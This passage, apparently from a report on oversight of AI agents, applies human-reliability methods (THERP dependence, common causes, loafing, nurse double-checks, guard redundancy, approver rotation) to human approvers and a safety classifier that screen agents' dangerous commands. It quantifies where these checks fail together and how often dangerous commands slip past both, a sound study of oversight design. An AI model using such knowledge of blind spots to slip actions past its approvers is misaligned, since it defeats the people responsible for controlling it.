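THERP, the method in their handbook, has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the conditional error probability. In these equations, k is the second person's base rate, the chance of error when the first task doesn't affect the second. The table applies the equations to the company's 100 dangerous requests a year, with p and k both at 1%.

| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | With k = 1% | Chance of at least one joint miss in a year |
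|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 5.95% | 5.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 39.7% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 63.4% |

Even low dependence makes the yearly risk nearly six times as high as the simple multiplication gives. It also keeps the conditional miss rate from falling below 1/20, so a second check can cut misses at most twentyfold, however careful the second approver is. If the second approver's base miss rate fell tenfold to 0.1%, the conditional rate would fall only from 5.95% to 5.1%. A second check can cut misses at most sevenfold under moderate dependence and twofold under high dependence.

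Dependence matters much less when approvers perform poorly, because a second check adds little either way. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86.4% of dangerous requests. Two people who each missed that share would together miss 74.6% if their checks were independent and 80.5% under high dependence.

The analyst has to judge which level applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close in time or place, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. If two levels seem equally plausible, the analyst should use the higher one. By these standards, two programmers on the same team who answer the same prompt within minutes of each other are far from independent.

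Their tax return example shows how the level of dependence can vary with the type of mistake. Someone who adds up a column and immediately adds it again in the same order will probably repeat any error, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes dependence low, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. After 24 hours, the two additions are practically independent. The delay helps little with an ambiguous instruction, though, because the person will probably interpret it the same way again. Similarly, an approver who returns to a request after a break may catch a detail they skimmed over, but not one they misunderstood.

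### Where the weights come from

The intermediate equations put the conditional error probability about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from the base rate to certainty. Swain and Guttmann chose these weights by judgement and called them "interim values" in the 1980 draft. They had dropped an earlier scheme of roughly 25%, 50% and 75% because even low dependence then gave much higher joint probabilities than independence did. A logarithmic scale gave joint probabilities that they thought were unrealistically low.

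Analysts still use them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the weights have no documented technical basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available. They combine the five equations into one:

q = (a + (100 − a)k) / 100

Here a is the degree of dependence as a percentage. It is 0 for zero dependence, 5 for low, about 14.3 for moderate, 50 for high and 100 for complete. An experiment gives a direct estimate of q, namely m/w, where w is the number of trials in which the first action failed and m is the number in which both actions failed. Putting m/w in place of q and solving for a gives

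a = 100(m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose a company has records of 50 dangerous requests that a first approver missed, and a second approver also missed 10 of them. With k at 1%, a is 100 × (10 − 0.5) / (50 × 0.99), or about 19%, which is between moderate and high dependence. Collecting the 50 records is the hard part, because a first approver who misses 1% of dangerous requests would have to review about 5,000 of them to miss 50.

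Yang and Park tested their estimator on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. (Professional operators rarely made mistakes on the simplified simulator.) In their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%, so the equation for low dependence would have been too optimistic for every pair. But each estimate comes from only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. For the pair with the lowest value, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, so the true conditional rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, a range that includes both independence and high dependence. All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure. A pair with none would have had a value of zero, so the examples probably make dependence look stronger than it usually was.

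They also looked for conditions that predict dependence. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the interface, and 28 points higher when they involved different kinds of mental activity, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are one task. They call the analysis preliminary. It used only one scenario, and k was taken from SPAR-H's base value of 0.001 instead of being measured. It is also limited as evidence about approval gates, because each pair consisted of two actions by the same student, not two people's judgements of the same request. The results support replacing THERP's weights with measured ones, but the weights for approvers would still have to be measured.

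### When the order of approvers changes the answer

THERP's equations can also give impossible results when two people have different error rates. Suppose one approver misses 1% of dangerous requests and a more careful colleague misses 0.1%. Under high dependence, the pair's joint miss rate is 0.5% if the careless approver goes first and 0.05% if the careful one does. If the two answer separately, the order should not matter. The 0.5% figure is also impossible because the careful approver can block any dangerous request and misses only 0.1% of them.

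Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, trace such conflicts to the form of the equations, which satisfy the laws of probability in both directions only when the two error rates are equal. They propose a scale that runs from independence to the greatest overlap the two rates allow. High dependence is halfway along it and gives a joint miss rate of about 0.05% in either order.

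The conflict is smaller if k is the second person's error rate without any influence from the first, as Swain and Guttmann define it. The careful approver might miss 0.1% when working alone but far more after seeing a colleague's approval. A joint miss rate of 0.5% would then be possible, and the company would have been safer with the careful approver alone. An analyst who gets such a result should check whether there is good reason to expect that much influence.

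### Approvers who never meet

Two approvers' misses can be dependent even if the approvers have never met and don't see each other's answers. Suppose 10% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and any approver misses 10% of those but none of the others. Each approver's overall miss rate is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Both approvers will miss a hard request 1% of the time (10% × 10%). Since one dangerous request in ten is hard, their joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times what it would be if their misses were independent. The company's yearly risk would be 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

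The first approver's miss reveals that the request is hard, so the chance that the second approver will also miss it is 10%, not 1%. More generally, if the two approvers find the same requests difficult,

joint miss rate = p² + variance of the miss rate across requests

In the example, p² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0009.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for computer programs. In redundant software, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the share of possible programs that would fail on it. They showed that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult. Failures can be dependent even when they are rare. In one of their examples, the average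 program failed on 1 input in 5,000. If failures were independent, five programs would have brought the system's failure probability below one in a billion. Because the inputs differed in difficulty, seventeen were needed.

They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse when more than half of the programs fail on the same inputs. The same would be true of approvers. If three people each had an 86.4% chance of approving a dangerous command, and their answers were independent, a majority would approve it 95% of the time. If any one of them could block it, the chance of it being approved would fall to 64.5%. So a company that adds approvers should let a single refusal stop the action, at least where a mistaken approval would be catastrophic, although this will also stop more safe requests.

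Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem and were told not to discuss it with one another. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million further test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. On 1,255 of the cases, at least two programs failed, but independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

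Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which gave wrong answers at the computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The experiment shows that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent, though Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not apply to other problems, and it may apply even less to people reading commands.

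A better approach may be to choose people who find different things difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that using different development methods reduces the chance that several programs fail at once. The same argument applies to approvers. If a database specialist misses 1% of dangerous requests, all of them about networks, and a network specialist misses 1%, all of them about databases, they will never miss the same request. This is called negative dependence: the second person is less likely than usual to miss what the first one missed. THERP leaves it out because Swain and Guttmann considered it rare in nuclear plants, but a company may be able to create some by choosing approvers with different weaknesses.

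### One cause behind both misses

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes more than one check fail. For approvers, the cause could be a screen that leaves out an important fact, a misleading summary written by the agent, or training that taught everyone the same wrong rule.

Suppose a misleading summary makes both approvers miss the same 0.5% of dangerous requests, and each independently misses about 0.5% of the rest. Each approver's miss rate is then about 1%, and their joint miss rate is just over 0.5%. About half of what gets past the first approver also gets past the second, which matches high dependence in THERP. If both approvers halved their miss rates on the other requests, the joint rate would hardly change. If the company corrected the summary, so that the affected requests were no harder than the rest, the joint rate would fall to 1 in 40,000.

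Swain and Guttmann give a similar example from plant maintenance. A technician has to calibrate three instruments and has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly. If that happens, all three instruments will appear to need adjustment. They estimate a 10% chance that, after adjusting the first, the technician will adjust the second without becoming suspicious, in which case the third will be miscalibrated too. The chance of miscalibrating all three is therefore 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, at 1% each, the chance would be 1 in a million.

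The shared cause can also be a temporary condition. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling recommends calculating the joint failure probability separately for each condition and then averaging the results. Suppose two approvers never affect each other, and each misses 0.5% of dangerous requests on nine days out of ten, but 5.5% on the tenth because of a release deadline. Each has an average miss rate of 1%, so treating their misses as independent gives a joint rate of 0.01%. Easterling's method gives 0.0325%, more than three times as high.

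More approvers are almost useless when a request can't be recognised from the prompt. If 10 of the company's 100 dangerous requests are like this, as in the earlier example, a second approver who sees the same prompt will reduce the expected misses only from 10.9 a year to about 10.01. The second approver would miss 92% of what the first missed, and a third would miss 99.9% of what both missed. THERP would understate this problem because it bases each conditional probability only on the previous failure, while every further miss is more evidence that the request was unrecognisable.

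Swain and Guttmann distinguish common causes from direct dependence, in which one person's failure itself changes the chance of the next failure, but they see little practical use in the distinction. The distinction is more useful for approval gates because the two kinds of dependence have different remedies. Hiding the first approver's answer from the second can prevent direct influence, but it doesn't remove a common cause such as a misleading summary that both approvers read.

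According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, researchers have made slow progress on dependence since THERP, and most methods still adjust each human failure as a whole instead of modelling what links it to the others. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-DEP, could help analysts identify these links. The agency invited public comment on it in November 2025. The analyst considers how a first failure would change the conditions for the second, and first decides whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. If they are in between, the analyst can use a quick estimate or work out in detail which conditions have become worse. For example, if the first approver wrongly notes that a command affects only a test server, the analyst would treat the second approver's information as less reliable and recalculate the miss rate.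 This still requires judgement, but unlike a label such as "moderate", it gives the company something specific to fix.

### Minimum joint error probabilities

Multiplying several small error probabilities can give an implausibly low figure. Some nuclear analysts therefore set a minimum for the chance that all the human actions in an accident sequence fail. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to NRC guidance that suggested a minimum of about 1 in 100,000. The reasoning was that analysts can seldom rule out events they don't usually model, such as an operator having a heart attack. Later guidance sometimes lowered the minimum to 1 in a million. Presley and colleagues say that neither value has a particular technical basis.

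There are still good reasons to set a minimum. Risk software discards very unlikely sequences to save time, so if an analyst wrongly assumes independence, it may discard an important one before anyone reviews it. The quality of dependence analysis also varies widely, and some shared causes, such as a poor safety culture or a series of distractions, are hard to include in any calculation. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 nuclear plant events, most of which involved 6 to 12 failures that were minor individually but serious in combination.

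Their main objection is that applying a minimum probability everywhere distorts the results. It can give the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances to recover and one with four or five, which hides the benefit of the extra chances. It also doesn't show what to improve at the plant. And it can count the same cause twice. If two accident sequences each get a minimum of 1 in 100,000, the model adds them to get 2 in 100,000, even if the reason for both minimums is the same heart attack. The equivalent mistake for an approval gate would be to apply a minimum to each of 100 dangerous requests and add up the results, when the worry is a single faulty display that would affect all 100.

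Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the minimum out of the best estimate and using it as a sensitivity test. The analyst repeats the calculation with the minimum in place and, if that would change the decision, examines the sequences responsible. Another approach, proposed by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, is to use different minimums for different types of accident. Its newer method (EPRI, 2026) adds known shared causes to the risk model as separate events and keeps a minimum only for unknown ones.

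The company can apply the sensitivity test to its approvals. If it assumes that three approvers with 1% miss rates are independent, it will calculate a joint miss rate of 1 in a million and a yearly risk of 0.01%. Setting a minimum joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000 per request raises the yearly risk to 0.1%. With a limit of 1%, the company would keep its plan, but with a limit of 0.05%, it would have to look for causes that could mislead all three approvers. THERP's equation for low dependence, the mildest level it models, gives a yearly risk of 0.35% for the same approvers, so a company that uses only the minimum could still underestimate its risk.

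## Do second checks work as well in practice as on paper?

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, often having two nurses check a drug before one of them gives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse compares the drug and dose with the original order without hearing what the other found. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect and the other confirms it. Multiplying the two nurses' miss rates to get the chance that both miss an error could only be right for independent checks, which are rare on real wards.

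### Two nurses and one dose

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses double-checked more than 90% of doses but did only about 1% of the checks independently. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and explained each step of the check. The nurses did an independent check for 36 and a primed check for 3,296. They skipped the check or left it incomplete for the other 231.

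The required checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. An error was any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. The checks may therefore have had a modest benefit, but second checks took up about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

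In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, nurses said they primed each other because they were short of people and time, and some thought an independent check of a familiar drug was pointless. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Programmers could easily come to feel the same about a command they approve every day. A programmer who messages a colleague "this one's fine, can you approve it too?" primes the colleague's check in the same way.

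Second checks looked more effective when nurses could choose whether to use them. Policy left double-checking optional for 1,577 of the Sydney doses, and nurses asked for it on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. Perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, and a colleague is more useful then. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the difference may only reflect that more careful nurses asked for them.

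The Sydney observations included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested this directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an independent double-check. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, and each had worked as well as a nurse checking alone, the pairs would have caught 88.6%. THERP's equation matches the actual result if dependence is set to about 49%, which is almost exactly its "high" level.

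The benefit of a second check differed greatly with nurses' experience. Among those with at least five years' experience, a second check raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%, a dependence of about 17%, close to THERP's "moderate". Among less experienced nurses, detection went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. These nurses also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, so part of the dependence calculated with the equation was probably a drop in effort by the first nurse.

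Smaller simulations give mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs detected planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs, so most pairs missed them either way. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had doubts. In a British simulation with 21 children's nurses, single checks caught 64% of the planted problems and double checks caught 88%, about what we would expect if the two checks were independent. Pairs can therefore achieve the full gain from a second check, at least when they know someone is studying them.

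The evidence from real wards is thinner. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. Only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured whether patients came to less harm. An older randomised trial found that errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given. A 29% reduction is worth having in a hospital, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold improvement you get on paper by multiplying two 1% miss rates.

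### Why a second checker can weaken the first

In psychology, social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It can make both people more likely to make mistakes from the start, whereas the dependence in THERP's equations raises the second person's chance of error only if the first has already made one.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment on second checks with 36 people in a simulated chemical-plant control room. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening the two readings behind it while they worked on other tasks. Those who thought they were solely responsible verified 112 on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses verified 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly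 more than one person working alone, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real gain.

The partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. Two people who each verified 85 at random would cover about 120 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. If each had verified as many as the people working alone, they would have covered about 137. The pairs therefore lost about half of their possible advantage, even though there was no sign of dependence between partners. In the formula p × q, the loss came from a higher p, and an analyst who only measured people working alone would not notice it.

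The automation in that experiment never failed. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the automation sometimes failed, and people who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than a single person.

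Loafing does the most damage when approvers are good. Suppose two people would each miss 1% of dangerous requests when working alone, but 10% when sharing the job. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 1%, so adding the second approver would achieve nothing. That takes a drop of only about 9% in the number of dangerous requests each person catches. If each caught 25% fewer, the pair would miss 6.6%, more than six times as many as one of them working alone. Loafing does less damage when approvers are less reliable. If each would miss a third alone, the same 25% drop would leave the pair missing a quarter, which is still better than one person working alone.

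Adding a second person may also fail to help when an automated system doesn't flag a problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to overlook such problems. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to overlook problems the automation had not flagged. This matters for a person who reviews requests after an automated classifier, because a dangerous request that the classifier allows arrives without a warning.

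### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A single cause can defeat the whole force, as when one guard is secretly working with the attackers. Guards may do less because they expect others to act, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

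In his illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never collapses. The table applies both rules to people checking a request, assuming that any of them can block it and that their misses are otherwise independent.

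| Checkers | Share caught, no shirking | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 91.7% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 0% | 91.2% |

Under both rules, a second checker helps and a third adds little or nothing. The rules differ mostly for larger groups, where Bunn's is easier to believe because many nuclear sites employ far more than six guards. Neither rule is based on measurements. Bunn said there was no public data on how strong these effects were, and recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged.

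Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common causes made the simulated system less secure as it added guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the common causes worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more vulnerable to common causes. A company could overcompensate by letting its agents attempt riskier work because adding a second approver made the gate seem stronger. That would increase the number of dangerous requests, and the figures in the table don't include such an increase.

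Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force can help. It has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with something that could cause a catastrophe, and such a rule protects against deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. Loafing seems a smaller concern there, because the rule's purpose is to stop any one person from acting alone. A company that fears a dishonest or hacked approver therefore has a reason to require two people, even if the second catches few honest mistakes.

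### What makes a second check worth having

The experiments suggest that people need to know someone will judge their individual results. Stein cites evidence that people who felt personally accountable made fewer automation-bias errors, while just following a procedure did not give the same protection. At an approval gate, this would mean recording each approver's answer separately and telling each approver how many dangerous requests they missed, not just how the team did.

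The second person also needs to start from the original material. For nurses, that means comparing the prepared dose with the order before seeing a colleague's check. For an approver, it would mean reading the user's instructions and the proposed action before seeing the first approver's answer or notes. In the March 2026 trial, only the experienced nurses clearly gained, which suggests that both people must also know the work well enough to disagree.

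A partner's apparent reliability may matter too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor one. If the same holds when people approve AI requests, a second person will add less the better the first check looks, which would be a problem for systems that put a person behind a classifier that is usually right.

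### A person and a classifier on the same commands

The counts from Anthropic's test of paid testers and its classifier are enough to measure how much their misses overlap. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The number both stopped and the number both missed can be calculated from each check's total.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
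|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In the test, 110 commands (10.4%) got past both the testers and the classifier. The testers missed 86.4% of commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so if their misses had been independent, 9.5% would have got past both. Testers with independent misses would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, so the overlap removed most of the expected benefit of adding a person. Real users refuse 3% of prompts, and refusing that share at random would have stopped three or four of the 116.

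Yang and Park's estimator turns these counts into a degree of dependence on THERP's scale, but the result depends on which check the analyst puts first. With the classifier first, there are 116 initial failures, 110 joint failures and a base failure rate of 86.4% for the testers. This gives a dependence of about 62%, above THERP's "high" level. With the testers first, there are 910 initial failures, the same 110 joint failures and a base failure rate of 11.0% for the classifier. This gives a dependence of about 1%, below "low".

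Both answers come from the same excess of about ten joint misses over the 100 expected under independence. The estimator divides that excess by the increase that complete dependence would bring. If the classifier goes first, complete dependence means that testers approve all 116 commands it allowed, which is 16 more than under independence, so the estimate is about 62%. If the testers go first, complete dependence means that the classifier allows all 910 commands they approved, which is 810 more than under independence, so the estimate is about 1%. But the second maximum is impossible, because the classifier allowed only 116 commands in total. Herberger and Boring's scale sets the maximum at the greatest overlap the two miss rates permit, which gives a dependence of 62% in either order.

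The 62% is imprecise because it rests on six refusals. Allowing for chance in that count alone, it could be anywhere from about 20% to 86%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the test included. If a few commands account for most of the classifier's misses, the 62% largely reflects how testers reacted to those few.

The change in the joint miss rate is more useful to someone designing a gate than either percentage. Adding the classifier to the testers cuts the miss rate from 86.4% to 10.4%. Adding the testers to the classifier cuts it only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers miss most dangerous commands. Even if their mistakes were completely independent of the classifier's, the rate would fall only to 9.5%.

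These figures come from scoring the testers and the classifier separately on the same commands. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier let through, they would have seen fewer dangerous ones and might have relied on the classifier, and both changes would probably have raised their miss rate. But the testers added so little that even if they had stopped reading altogether, the joint miss rate would have risen only to the classifier's own 11.0%.

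The joint figure also assumes that either check can stop the action. But when Claude Code's classifier blocks something, the agent may ask the user to approve it. Suppose every block had gone to someone like the testers, whose answer was final. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. Adding the 116 it allowed gives 916 misses, or 87.0%, slightly worse than the testers alone. People would surely look harder at a command if they knew a classifier had blocked it, but the calculation shows how much the miss rate depends on who makes the final decision. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, Anthropic has removed the option to approve a blocked action, so the user must instead leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

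### Do weakly related errors make the pair safe?

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI checker can make people much safer. The paper responds to a laboratory-hazard test whose makers judged AI models unsafe for scoring below 70%. In Radpour's main example, a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 70%. Multiplying their miss rates (20% × 30%) shows that the pair misses 6%. If the person is tired and spots only half, the pair misses 15%.

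Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the errors are independent, though Radpour requires only that they be weakly related. With those rates, the pair could miss anything from 0% of hazards, if the person and the AI system never miss the same one, to 20%, if the system catches nothing that the person misses. Radpour expects the true figure to be near 6% because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. The Anthropic test supports the point about tiredness, since the classifier's block rate stayed flat over long sessions while the testers' refusals fell.

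Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced the rate of diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is a large gain, but about 55% of the errors remained. If an independent checker had caught 70% of the original errors and doctors had always taken its advice, 30% would have remained. The AI systems in those studies may have been less accurate than such a checker, or the doctors may have ignored good advice or made the same mistakes as the AI.

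By Anthropic's counts, Radpour's claim holds when a classifier is added to a careless person's review. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts a joint rate of 9.5%, close to the actual 10.4%, and both are far below the person's 86.4% alone. The claim fails when the same person is added to a classifier already in place. This second case matters to companies that have made a classifier the default, because they need to know how much bringing the person back would help.

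For the claim to apply there, the person must be good at catching the particular requests that the classifier wrongly allows. A low average miss rate doesn't guarantee this, since people may find those same requests hard. The person must also stay careful after learning that a classifier has screened everything. Radpour calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case. For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's. That would help here, but it would give up most of the time a classifier saves. Finally, either check must be able to stop the action, so people must tolerate false refusals from both. Radpour treats false alarms as mere friction, but users can turn off a gate they find too annoying.

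To meet its 1% yearly limit, the company in the running example needs a joint miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. If its classifier misses 11% of dangerous requests, its approvers can miss no more than about 1 in 1,100 of those it lets through, but Anthropic's testers missed 110 out of 116.

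## What does rotating approvers change?

A company with two approvers can have them take turns instead of both reviewing every request. This takes no more reviewing time than having one approver, because each request is still reviewed only once, but if that reviewer approves a dangerous request, nobody else has a chance to stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish shifts, which spread long or high-stakes oversight over several people, from rotations, which move one person between tasks, and from enforced breaks. A break can restore an approver's attention. A change of task can also preserve skill, for instance if a programmer who approves an agent's database commands still writes some by hand regularly. A shift change brings in another person's judgement, and so does a break or a change of task if the agent can't wait and somebody has to stand in.

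### When one approver is weaker

Suppose two people share the company's 100 dangerous requests a year. One never misses and the other misses 2%, so their average miss rate is 1%. The table compares four ways of dividing the work, assuming neither person's miss rate changes.

| Who answers | Dangerous requests reaching the weaker approver | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
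| Each takes a fixed half | 50 | 1.0 | 63.6% |
| A random draw for every request | About 50 | 1.0 | 63.4% |
| One random draw for the whole year | 0 or 100 | 1.0 | 43.4% |
| The weaker approver gets most of them | 80 | 1.6 | 80.1% |

The company should expect one miss a year under any rota that makes each person equally likely to get any dangerous request. The rota changes only how the misses cluster. Drawing one person for the whole year gives the lowest chance of any miss that year, because all the misses then fall in the years when the company draws the weaker person.

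A company that keeps one approver faces a yearly risk of either zero or 86.7%, depending on whom it drew, and 43.4% is the average of the two. A company that rotates the two approvers faces a risk of about 63% every year. For catastrophic harm, rotation is worse in the long run. Over ten years, a company that rotated would be almost certain to have at least one miss, while a company that drew one person and kept them would have a 50% chance.

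Finding out which approver is weaker would be much better, but that requires testing each person separately. A test that pools both people's answers would give a miss rate of 1% whether each missed 1% or one of them made all the mistakes.

The average miss rate also understates the risk if dangerous requests reach the weaker approver more often. This could easily happen when shifts are assigned by time of day. If the weaker approver works evenings, when the company runs its deployments and clean-ups, they might receive 80 of the 100 dangerous requests. The staff's average miss rate would still be 1%, but the yearly risk would be 80.1%.

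Real approvers differ by more than this. In the study of hidden code defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of defects that beginners did, and intermediate programmers fell in between at 39.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only 36 participants, but it suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the agent.

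### Replacing tired approvers

Rotation can lower the miss rate itself if it interrupts fatigue or habituation, but not below a fresh approver's rate. For the staff whose miss rate doubles from 1% to 2% halfway through each shift, bringing in fresh people at that point would cut the yearly risk from 78.0% to 63.4%. Anthropic's paid testers had less to gain, because fresh testers stopped only about 12 more dangerous commands in every 100 than testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

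Some habituation builds up over months, and a short break may do little to reduce it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They left an average of 1.01 comments on the code per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%.

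The agents may have written better code over time, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which we would not expect if better code were the whole explanation. In the same projects, reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the agents' work. But if experience with agents is what makes people lenient, rotation within a fixed group only delays the problem. Five reviewers sharing the work would each take five times as long as a single reviewer to reach a given number of reviews, but all five would be lenient by then. Lasting protection would require either new people or time away that reverses the effect, and the study did not test whether time away works.

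### Time limits for baggage screeners

Airports already limit how long people spend on a similar job. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop reviewing them for at least 10 minutes. They often do other work in between, such as searching passengers.

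The limit has a weak basis. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), it did not come from research on X-ray screening. Citing an airport security expert, the paper says the limit is believed to have come from general vigilance research.

A four-month study at an international airport tested longer screening sessions. Software added pictures of threats to the X-rays of real bags and recorded whether the screeners noticed them. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The first group found 85.5% of the test threats and the second found 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection declined over time only when screeners were working through images quickly, which was the case for about 15% of images.

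Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the result does not show that everyone can screen for an hour. About 1 image in 46 contained a test threat, and the software told screeners immediately whether they had caught it. Most approvers see dangerous requests far less often and get no such feedback, so their attention may fade sooner.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, found a larger decline when screeners worked at a fast pace. Among those who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Detection stayed stable at a slower pace.

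The largest of these studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners in sessions of about 20 minutes. Detection fell slightly during a session, and faster when the workload was high. By its estimates, one standard deviation more time on the task lowers a typical screener's detection rate by about a third of a percentage point, while a screener one standard deviation worse than average has a detection rate about seven points lower. Working in a quiet room away from the checkpoint raised detection by 1.14 points. An airport would therefore probably gain more from choosing and training its screeners well, or from moving them somewhere quieter, than from shortening a 20-minute session.

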